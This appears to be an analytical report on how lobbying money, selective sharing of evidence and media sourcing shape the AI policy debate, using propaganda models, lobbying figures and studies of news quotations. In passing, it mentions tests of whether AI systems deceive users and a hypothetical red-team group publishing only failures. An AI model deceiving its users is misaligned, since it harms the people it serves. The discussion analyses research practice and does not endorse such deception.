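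A success is 1.5 times as likely if B's rate is 60% as if it is 40%, so each success adds ln(1.5), or about 0.405, to a listener's log-odds that the rate is 60%. Each failure subtracts the same amount. An average result has six successes and four failures, which moves the listener's log-odds about 0.81 toward the truth.

By chance, about 16.6% of ten-trial experiments will have four or fewer successes and so point the other way. That is roughly 3.3 of the 20 results in each round. Each of these results moves a listener by −1.15 on average, so a propagandist who shares all of them moves the listener by about −3.81 per round.

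Each round, someone who also hears four scientists directly gets +3.24 from them and still drifts toward the false belief by 0.57. Someone who hears five gets +4.05 and drifts toward the truth by 0.24. If both start out 25% confident in B and their evidence is exactly average, after ten rounds the first is about 0.1% confident in B and the second about 79%. Without the propagandist, both would be almost certain of the truth.

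This calculation lets the propagandist repeat results that the listener has already heard from a scientist, so the listener counts them twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because people do give repeated evidence more weight. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the general pattern remained. In the example, the break-even point falls from 4.7 scientists to 3.8, so hearing from four is enough.

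The difficulty of the question matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for other true success rates, and the rival hypothesis always assumes a rate as far below 50% as the true rate is above it.

| B's true success rate | Results pointing the wrong way | Scientists (of 20) a listener must hear to drift toward the truth | The same, if nobody counts a result twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 16 | 9 |
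| 60% | 17% | 5 | 4 |
| 70% | 5% | 1 | 1 |

Larger experiments also help. If each experiment had 100 trials instead of ten and the success rate were 60%, fewer than 2% of results would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would often have nothing to share.

More surprisingly, a larger scientific community can make the listener's beliefs less accurate. If the number of scientists doubles to 40 but the listener still has time to hear from only five, the propagandist's pull doubles to −7.6, and a listener who was moving toward the truth starts moving away from it. Earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggested that scientists sometimes do better when they communicate less, because they don't all settle on an early mistake. But they also take longer to agree, and if a propagandist is already winning, a longer controversy provides more rounds in which to collect misleading results.

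The policy makers are only partly rational, because they weigh each result correctly but ignore how it reached them. A listener who knew the propagandist's rule could learn a lot from the number of results shared. If B were the worse action, about 12.7 of the 20 results in each round would favour A, so a propagandist who can find only three or four such results is providing evidence for B. Real audiences seldom know how many results a speaker had to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might adjust for filtered evidence, but they note earlier work in which some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources led to permanent polarization.

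### Paying for studies and publishing some of them

The second method in the model is biased production. The propagandist runs experiments on B as an honest scientist would, then publishes only the ones that favour A. A propagandist with a larger budget misleads policy makers more. Under this method, extra independent scientists always help policy makers, because the propagandist doesn't use their results.

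With a fixed budget, the propagandist misleads readers most by running the smallest possible studies. Suppose the propagandist in the worked example can afford 1,000 trials of B. An honest report of all of them would move a reader by about +81. If each trial counts as a separate study, the propagandist can discard about 600 successes and publish 400 failures, which moves the reader by −162. If the propagandist runs 100 studies of ten trials each, those that favour A add up to only about −19. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost never favour A, leaving nothing to publish. The propagandist can't leave out a large study's successes without also leaving out its failures.

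Honest scientists also create opportunities to select misleading evidence when they split their resources among many small studies. They have reason to do so because universities reward frequent publication and journals prefer positive findings. Weatherall and colleagues recommend giving more credit for large studies, including those that find nothing, and combining small ones before publication.

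They conclude that selective sharing is often a better strategy for an industry than funding research, particularly on a difficult question that many scientists are studying. It costs less and can't produce an unwelcome result. The findings also come from independent scientists, so critics can't dismiss them as company science.

### Why balanced reporting can mislead

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to deceive. In another version of the model, policy makers get all their information from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. If no new result favours one side, the journalist repeats an old one. This is a simplified form of the Fairness Doctrine, under which US regulators required broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way.

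With balanced reporting, policy makers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them. Balance never did better than these alternatives in any setting tried. In the worked example, a balanced pair of results moves a listener by about +0.44 per round, compared with +1.62 for two random results. The listener still learns from balanced coverage because results favouring B tend to be stronger, but never learns that they are also almost four times as common. Boykoff and Boykoff's newspaper study found the same loss of proportion in climate change reporting.

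Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a journalist who reported only surprising results. Policy makers sometimes ended up with the wrong belief, but the outcome depended so heavily on the size of the experiments that the researchers called it ambiguous. The model therefore does not firmly support the complaint that a taste for dramatic stories distorts public belief.

### Funding researchers who already agree

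*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how money can bias a whole field without changing any researcher's mind. Industrial selection means funding the honest researchers whose methods or views already suit the funder. The paper's main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

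Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The well-funded researchers published more and gained influence, and their measure gradually became standard, even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, according to one estimate.

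Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers comparing a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors the drug enough. The extra trials give those researchers more influence on their colleagues' beliefs. They also train more of the newcomers, since a newcomer's chance of copying a researcher's method equals that researcher's share of all the trials.

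Even modest funding made the simulated research community less likely to reach the right answer, although every researcher in it was honest and unaffected by the money. When all the researchers used the same method, the funding had no such effect, because the company had nothing to select. But variety in methods also reduced accuracy without industry funding, so a field's wrong conclusion doesn't prove that industry money caused it.

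Independent funding could make the problem worse. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those the company had already made productive. The community did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

A funder can also choose to support research on convenient subjects. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how accurate and often high-quality research is used in this way to mislead people about something else.

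Industrial selection weakens a researcher's common defence that "I held this view before anyone paid me." This may be true, and it is a good answer to a charge of corruption, but it doesn't answer the charge that the funder chose the researcher for that view and made it more prominent than it would otherwise have been.

### How much a model can show

Weatherall and colleagues say their simulations provide "how-potentially" information, meaning that the model is realistic enough to explore processes that might really occur. This is a stronger claim than the one often made about such simulations, that they show only what could possibly happen. The researchers accept that modelling alone can't establish what happened with tobacco, but they think the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe the strategy delayed regulation. They also say that strategies that worked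 before are "very likely to succeed now and in the future". That prediction is harder to defend, because the model doesn't account for whether audiences learn from earlier campaigns.

Frey and Šešelja are more sceptical of this kind of simulation, and argue in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that its results tell us little about real science until researchers have tested whether they survive changes to the assumptions. Weatherall and colleagues did some of this testing by varying the number of scientists, the size of the experiments, the difference between A and B, and which scientists the policy makers heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that building a different kind of model is a stronger test. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* applied this test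 with a less simplified model in which scientists exchange arguments, and still found industry influence to be a plausible threat.

The form of communication matters too. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad compared groups that shared raw evidence, averaged their beliefs or told each other what they believed. Sharing evidence or averaging beliefs generally helped, depending on the conditions. Groups that only exchanged statements of belief usually did worse than groups that didn't communicate at all. Legislators and the public mostly learn about AI from such statements, for example that one famous scientist is worried or that another is not. Weatherall's model doesn't cover this kind of communication.

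### Applying it to AI

The model fits best where researchers can study the same question many times, such as whether a hiring system discriminates or whether heavy chatbot use harms people's health. Someone judging a claim about such a question should ask how many comparable studies exist and how the speaker chose among them. A think tank that cites only the reassuring studies from a mixed literature is filtering the evidence, even if every study it cites is excellent. Tracing repeated claims to their origin also helps, since ten articles may rest on one small experiment. The best protection in the model is hearing directly from many independent researchers, but that is difficult when companies control the data.

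Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that selective publishing and industrial selection already affect research on digital technology. O'Connor, who also worked on the tobacco model, helped create the theory they apply, so their paper can't count as independent confirmation. Industrial selection should be visible in who receives money. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looks for this pattern by measuring how far firms invest in particular researchers.

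The model fits the dispute over AI catastrophe badly. Nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe. Researchers can repeatedly test whether an AI system deceives its users, but they disagree about how much such tests reveal about a future disaster. In the model, everyone knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis, so they can all agree on how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another.

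The modellers also know that B is better, so they can tell who the propagandist is. In the AI debate, each camp believes it is defending the truth against the other's propaganda. An observer who doesn't know which camp is right can still detect filtering by comparing the evidence a speaker cites with all the available evidence.

The decision in the model also differs from the one a real government faces. The simulated policy makers need only work out which action is more likely to be better, so their threshold is a credence of 0.5. A government might reasonably take precautions against a catastrophe that it considers only 5% likely. To prevent those precautions, a propagandist would have to push the government's estimate much lower than in the model.

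The same mathematics applies to a propagandist who wants to spread alarm. If the reassuring hypothesis were true, someone who passed on only the frightening results would mislead listeners by the same amounts. A safety group that tried 1,000 prompts on an AI system and published only the failures would be using the most effective form of biased production. The failures would be good evidence that the system can misbehave, since one genuine case is enough to show that, but readers could not tell how often it misbehaves unless the group also reported the number of attempts.

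The model has only one propagandist, whereas the AI debate has people filtering evidence in both directions. In the worked example, a second propagandist who shared every result favouring B would add about +20 per round to the first one's −3.8. Together they would give the listener all the informative results, for a total of +16.2, the same as an honest account of all 20 experiments. The listener gets this full picture only if both propagandists reach them and can pass on everything they find. If one can afford to reach many more people than the other, listeners who hear only the richer side get an uncorrected, filtered account.

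## Counting the lobbying and philanthropic money on each side

Which side of the AI debate has more money depends heavily on how one counts. Published figures differ because the people compiling them make different choices about whose money to include, what it must have been spent on, which period to cover and which side each payer is on. Anyone comparing the two sides' totals should write down those choices before adding anything up. Deciding which side a payer is on is unusually hard here because Anthropic sells AI and also lobbies for safety standards.

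### What the public records leave out

In the United States, organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies above a small threshold must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A company with its own lobbyists reports everything it spent on federal lobbying, including fees to outside firms. Those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two kinds of report counts those fees twice. Filers must also name the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. A company that spends $1 million lobbying on AI, taxes and trade doesn't have to disclose how much of it went to AI.

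The reports show little of the spending in state capitals, where legislators have proposed many of the AI laws that companies oppose. They also miss most advertising, public relations and strategic advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes how TurbineOne, a defence company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to talk about AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists lobbying as one of 27 ways in which companies can influence regulation.

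Safety advocates' spending appears in different records. US charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending and grants, with a separate schedule for lobbying. The public copy normally omits donors' names and can appear more than a year after the spending it describes. Private foundations must list their grants, but rich donors can also give through companies, which file no such return, or through donor-advised funds, which conceal whose money paid for a particular grant. Tax law also restricts lobbying by charities. Those that opt for a fixed spending limit can spend no more than $1 million a year on it, however large they are. Advocacy organisations with a different tax status can lobby without that limit, and the Center for AI Safety, for example, has set one up alongside its charity.

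The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, Commission and Council. Companies estimate their annual lobbying costs and report them as a range, while non-commercial groups declare their entire budget. A charity with one employee in Brussels and a large research programme elsewhere can therefore look like a bigger lobbyist than a company that spends far more on lobbying.

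### What technology companies spend in Washington

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that it spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. This is about the same as in the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

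The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars, with both figures where two counts differ.

| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google or Alphabet | 13.1 or 16.6 | 2.9 or 4.1 | 3.6 or 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 or 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 or 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
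| OpenAI | 1.8 (July to December only) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The higher figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Raw Story reported the group's totals for 2025, and Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, republished the group's list for early 2026. The lower figures come from Bloomberg and from news reports such as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The gap for Alphabet in 2025 is $3.5 million, more than Anthropic spent on federal lobbying that year. It probably arises because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries and some counts include only one of them.

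OpenAI and Anthropic spend little by comparison, but their spending is growing quickly. Four years ago, neither they nor Nvidia had a federal lobbyist, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The older companies' spending has been flatter. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts the combined total for seven technology giants at $21.25 million in the second quarter, almost unchanged from the first. The eight largest US defence contractors spent $19.68 million.

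Andreessen Horowitz is harder to place in the table because much of the lobbying it pays for concerns cryptocurrency and defence. Bloomberg Government found that the firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025 for work that included AI, over three times as much as in 2024. The American Bazaar reported that the firm's lobbying spending for part of 2025 was slightly more than the $1.40 million spent by the National Venture Capital Association, which represents the whole industry. Sequoia Capital, another large venture firm, had spent $120,000.

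Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had worked on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Amazon with 48, Google with 45, Andreessen Horowitz with 42 and Nvidia with 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists.

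Tanglis and O'Grady wrote the study for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more AI regulation, but they explain their method clearly and anyone can repeat it. The method's main weakness is that it counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else. Many of these lobbyists worked for companies in health care, finance and manufacturing, most of which have little reason to care whether people fear an AI catastrophe.

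The study also shows who the lobbyists worked for. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups had 5,016 AI lobbyists in 2025 and all other clients had 1,094. The second figure includes unions, universities and other campaigners as well as safety groups, so corporate clients had at least 4.6 times as many AI lobbyists as safety groups, and probably far more.

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. This figure overstates the firms' income from AI work because it includes the whole fee whenever a filing mentions AI among other subjects, and because the search terms include "robotics", "smart glasses" and "internet of things". But it leaves out lobbying that companies report themselves, which includes most of Meta's spending.

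### Brussels

The most widely quoted EU figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence over EU policy. In October 2025 it and the German group LobbyControl added up the lobbying costs that 733 digital companies and trade associations declared in the EU's Transparency Register. The total was about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The companies and associations employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta declared the most, at €10 million.

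The campaigners are not neutral, but the numbers come from the companies' own declarations. They cover everything digital companies discuss with the EU, including competition law, privacy and advertising, so nobody can isolate a figure for AI. A later Financial Times analysis, summarised in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026), found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Parliament and Commission officials than any single European company.

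### Who pays for safety advocacy

The largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese estimated that it had given about $336 million to AI safety since it began. That estimate is now more than three years old, so the current total must be higher. Most of the money went to research, training and university centres. One of the largest AI safety grants was $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and is now one of the companies in the lobbying table.

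In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, valued the gift at about $665 million. Politico pointed out in 2024 that this far exceeded the budgets of other groups in the debate. But that was the gift's value on receipt, when the token's price was swinging wildly, and a fund that size can pay for many years of work, so it is not directly comparable to an annual budget.

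These donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Moskovitz has also invested in the company. Donors who believe AI is dangerous may therefore also profit when AI companies do well.

Smaller groups, including the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and Americans for Responsible Innovation, do most of the direct lobbying for safety rules. They file the same federal disclosures as companies. Their combined spending is small enough that omitting one or two groups can change the total considerably.

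Donors can also influence legislators without lobbying. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congress has few technical staff, so a free adviser is valuable. An adviser who drafts questions and briefings may have more influence than a lobbyist who gets one meeting. Critics said the fellows directed attention toward distant catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon's supporters replied that the offices chose the fellows and directed their work.

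Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies were paying for fellows too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that placed AI advisers in the Senate. Neither programme appears in lobbying totals, and a count that adds one should also add the other.

### The claim that alarm is better funded

Some critics think most of the money backs those who warn about AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that the movement against existential risk did not grow naturally. She says effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good with their money, spent about $500 million building it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI in 2025, has described a network connecting the same donors to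 Anthropic and to former Biden officials. Earle (2026) writes in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that the company "helped seed a growing AI panic" among legislators.

Weiss-Blatt's figure is plausible, because McAleese's estimate for Open Philanthropy alone accounts for two thirds of it and several other donors gave tens of millions. The money also helped create a profession, since many people who now work on AI safety received a grant, fellowship or salary from these donors.

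The donors' total of about $500 million covers roughly a decade, so it does not show that alarm is better funded. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia spent $71.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025 alone, by the lower counts. The donors' total is seven times that amount, but it averages $50 million a year, and on an annual basis the companies lead by 1.4 to one. Neither ratio is very informative, since most of the grants paid for research and most of the lobbying concerned other subjects. Donors' giving also grew over the period, which the annual average does not reflect.

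The complaint was stronger in 2022 and early 2023 than it is now. By then, donors had been funding work on catastrophic risk for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby. Google and Microsoft had plenty of lobbyists but little reason to argue about extinction risk, because no bill addressed it. On that subject, the safety donors may well have outspent everyone else. Since then, the companies have hired lobbyists, and their investors have put large sums into super PACs.

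Advocates of regulation exaggerate as well. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article from POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. But the same article lists Anthropic among the three companies whose lobbying has risen, and notes that some companies favour more oversight.

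### One comparison under three rules

The seven companies in the lobbying table together spent $45.2 million in the first half of 2026, the latest period with published figures for all of them. OpenAI spent $2.2 million of this, Anthropic $3.6 million and the five larger companies $39.4 million. The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft are from Issue One.

For the other column, this report assumes that safety groups spent $2 million on lobbying over the same six months. That figure is not a count, but it is enough to show how the rules affect the result.

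The first rule counts all lobbying by the seven companies. The second counts only lobbying about AI. Companies do not break down their spending by subject, so this rule includes everything OpenAI and Anthropic spent and uses three different guesses for the share of the larger companies' spending that concerned AI. The third rule uses the same guesses but counts Anthropic's spending on the safety side.

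| Rule | Share of larger companies' lobbying counted | Industry column ($ million) | Safety column ($ million) | Industry to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology lobbying | All | 45.2 | 2.0 | 23 to 1 |
| AI lobbying only | None | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 to 1 |
| AI lobbying only | 10% | 9.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 to 1 |
| AI lobbying only | 25% | 15.6 | 2.0 | 7.8 to 1 |
| AI lobbying, Anthropic moved | None | 2.2 | 5.6 | 1 to 2.5 |
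| AI lobbying, Anthropic moved | 10% | 6.1 | 5.6 | 1.1 to 1 |
| AI lobbying, Anthropic moved | 25% | 12.1 | 5.6 | 2.2 to 1 |

Between the two extremes, the ratio shifts from 23 to one in industry's favor to 2.5 to one in favor of the side warning about AI risk, a 57-fold change. Using the same federal disclosures and the same assumption about safety groups, someone could honestly report the first figure to argue that industry money drowns out the warnings, or the second to argue that alarm is better funded.

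That assumption has a limited effect on the ratios. If safety groups really spent $4 million, the first ratio would fall to 11 to one. The ratio most favorable to the alarm side, which counts Anthropic with the safety groups, would rise only from 2.5 to 3.4, because Anthropic supplies most of the safety money in that count. Adding $1 million to the industry side for Andreessen Horowitz would lower that ratio from 2.5 to 1.7.

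The more important unknown is how much of the larger companies' lobbying concerned AI. Under the third rule, industry stays ahead if that share was more than about 9%, and it was probably higher. In 2025 Meta had 55 lobbyists working at least partly on AI, and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Google lobbied on at least a dozen bills about AI and children's online safety in the last quarter of that year. So industry probably spends more on AI lobbying even without Anthropic, but by a much smaller margin than the headline totals suggest.

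Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on either side. According to Axios, the company's second-quarter lobbying covered AI safety standards, but also Defense Department procurement and AI in health care, which are ordinary business interests. It would be more careful to list Anthropic separately and report the ratio between the two sides with and without it.

### How to spot counting errors

Money promised or donated is often mistaken for money spent. Earle's $40 million consists of two donations from Anthropic to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, but the same article says that the group had "kept most of its powder dry". Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, adds that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. Sums described as "pledged", "committed" or "raised" may not have been spent, so they need to be checked against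 what the recipient paid out. Counting both a donation and the advertisements it later bought would count the same money twice.

General lobbying is often counted as AI lobbying because the same companies do both. Issue One's total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026 includes trade associations, as well as ByteDance and Snap, which are best known for social media apps. It also seems to omit Amazon. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of about $20 million, and the companies it lists account for nearly all of that without Amazon. The list of companies is therefore worth checking before quoting the total.

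A subheading in Issue One's analysis gives the $41.8 million as spending between April and June, but the text says January to June. The text is right, because dividing the sum by the 181 days in those six months gives about $231,000 a day, which matches the headline. Using the subheading's dates would roughly double the quarterly figure.

Changing sources partway through a comparison can create a false trend. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. One possible explanation is that POGO added outside firms' reports to the companies' own. Comparing POGO's third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figure would show a 70% increase instead of 23%.

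Research grants and lobbying are different kinds of spending, so comparing them inflates whichever side has more research. A grant to study how a language model works may produce evidence that advocates later use, but it doesn't pay anyone to lobby a senator. If safety research counts as advocacy, research by AI companies and the academics they support should count too, and it costs far more than the philanthropic grants. Comparing lobbying with lobbying and research with research is simpler. A comparison is suspect if one side's figure comes from lobbying disclosures and the other's from a list of grants.

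AI lobbying totals include money spent on issues other than AI risk, so they don't measure how much is spent on denying it. A company may lobby for a faster grid connection for its data centre, for example, without ever discussing whether AI is dangerous. Bloomberg Government's total includes more than $1 million from the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies. OpenAI's filings for the second quarter of 2026 mention copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. The subjects listed in filings are a useful first check, although "artificial intelligence" on its own could mean almost anything.

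## Measuring who gets heard

Spending on a public debate matters only if people hear the messages it funds. Researchers usually measure a group's share of voice as its proportion of all quotations, mentions or appearances. The result can change depending on which articles or hearings they sample, what they count and how they categorize speakers. Someone a newspaper only mentions has less of a voice than someone it quotes, and a count of people quoted gives a chief executive quoted for six paragraphs the same weight as a campaigner quoted for half a sentence.

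### Who newspapers quote

Industry was already prominent in news about AI before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as on government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. Nielsen reviews several such studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concludes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value.

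Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden analysed 1,000 articles for *Reframing AI in Civil Society* (2023), which they wrote for the consultancy Rootcause. In a passage that Birhane and colleagues reproduce, they reported that journalists quoted corporate actors far more than anyone else, and that none of the 25 most quoted people or organisations came from civil society. Campaigners repeat this finding more than any other.

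A top-25 list doesn't measure a group's total share of quotations. Suppose the articles contained 3,000 quotations and the 25th name on the list had ten of them. If 150 campaigners had four quotations each, they would supply a fifth of the total, but none would make the list. Reporters return to a few famous executives, while civil society consists of many small groups, so the ranking will tend to understate civil society's share. The research also had a funder with an interest in the subject. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* says the fund supported the research and aims to increase the power of public interest groups over AI.

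The best-known figures for a single newspaper come from Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's fuller account of the same study, reports that civil society made up 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of the people mentioned. Birhane and colleagues restate the 67% figure as the newspaper quoting company representatives 67% of the time, but Barakat's figure is a share of the people quoted and doesn't measure how often each was quoted.

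Barakat also looked at how the articles described people. Reporters tended to call industry insiders "experts", but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and presented many other outsiders as sceptics. These descriptions are better evidence of unequal treatment than the percentages, because some of the industry's share reflects what the news was about. One article in the sample, for example, had to mention Elon Musk because it reported that a judge had dismissed his company X's lawsuit against a group that studies online hate.

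Media coverage is spread unevenly among AI companies. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* draws on 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious one, had 4%. Carma sells media measurement to companies, and its figures count all coverage, including criticism.

Studies of tone fit less well with the idea that industry controls the story. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they often stressed "impending dangers" and that only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of reporting by leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which found the coverage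 more critical than researchers had assumed.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an article can quote mostly executives and still frighten its readers. Which danger an article describes also matters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage overall emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks over risks from people's interactions with AI systems, though the pattern differed significantly between countries. Readers could therefore hear a lot about jobs and electricity but little about chatbots that harm their users.

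### Influence tactics in news reports

Birhane and colleagues searched the news for reports of companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles such as officials who join firms they used to regulate, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public discussion. One mechanism in the last category, "undermining risks/harms", is close to threat deflation. It covers disregarding, hiding or minimising actual or potential harm.

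They then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports, selected from 24,629 search results. The searches covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025 that included AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

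Disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%) were among the most frequent mechanisms. Most of these cases concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, so they have little to do with whether the public hears enough about AI risk. The results also differed widely by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but 3% of the Reuters articles, and people moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles but 5% of the Reuters articles. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news because the forum collection consisted of articles about capture.

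Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used. Forty-nine articles contained at least one.

| Argument | All 100 articles | Forum articles | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Rules are red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness comes first | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% | 12% | 5% |

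The national interest, including the idea of an AI race, ranked third, between red tape and competitiveness. Less common arguments were that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, that rules limit freedom and that industry can regulate itself. None of the 11 recurring arguments is that AI is harmless. The paper charts a count for "undermining risks/harms" but gives no number in the text and draws no conclusion from it. The study therefore suggests that industry mostly argues about the drawbacks of rules, which a company can do without saying how dangerous AI is.

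The labels required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for 44 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some labels also required the readers to assume a motive. An official who repeats an industry position and ignores others counts as having adopted the industry's framing, although the official may have held that view all along. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their study cannot support their call for policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The European AI & Society Fund, which backed the Rootcause count, also helps fund Birhane's laboratory.

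### Witnesses before the Senate

Speakers are easier to count in hearings than in news, because the list of witnesses is short and public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but her methods section gives 21 witnesses, all listed in her appendix. Counting the industry representatives in the appendix gives several possible answers.

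| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People whom Leach places only in the technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| The same, plus people she places in both industry and research | 11 | 52% |
| The same, plus people who used to have a role in the industry | 13 | 62% |

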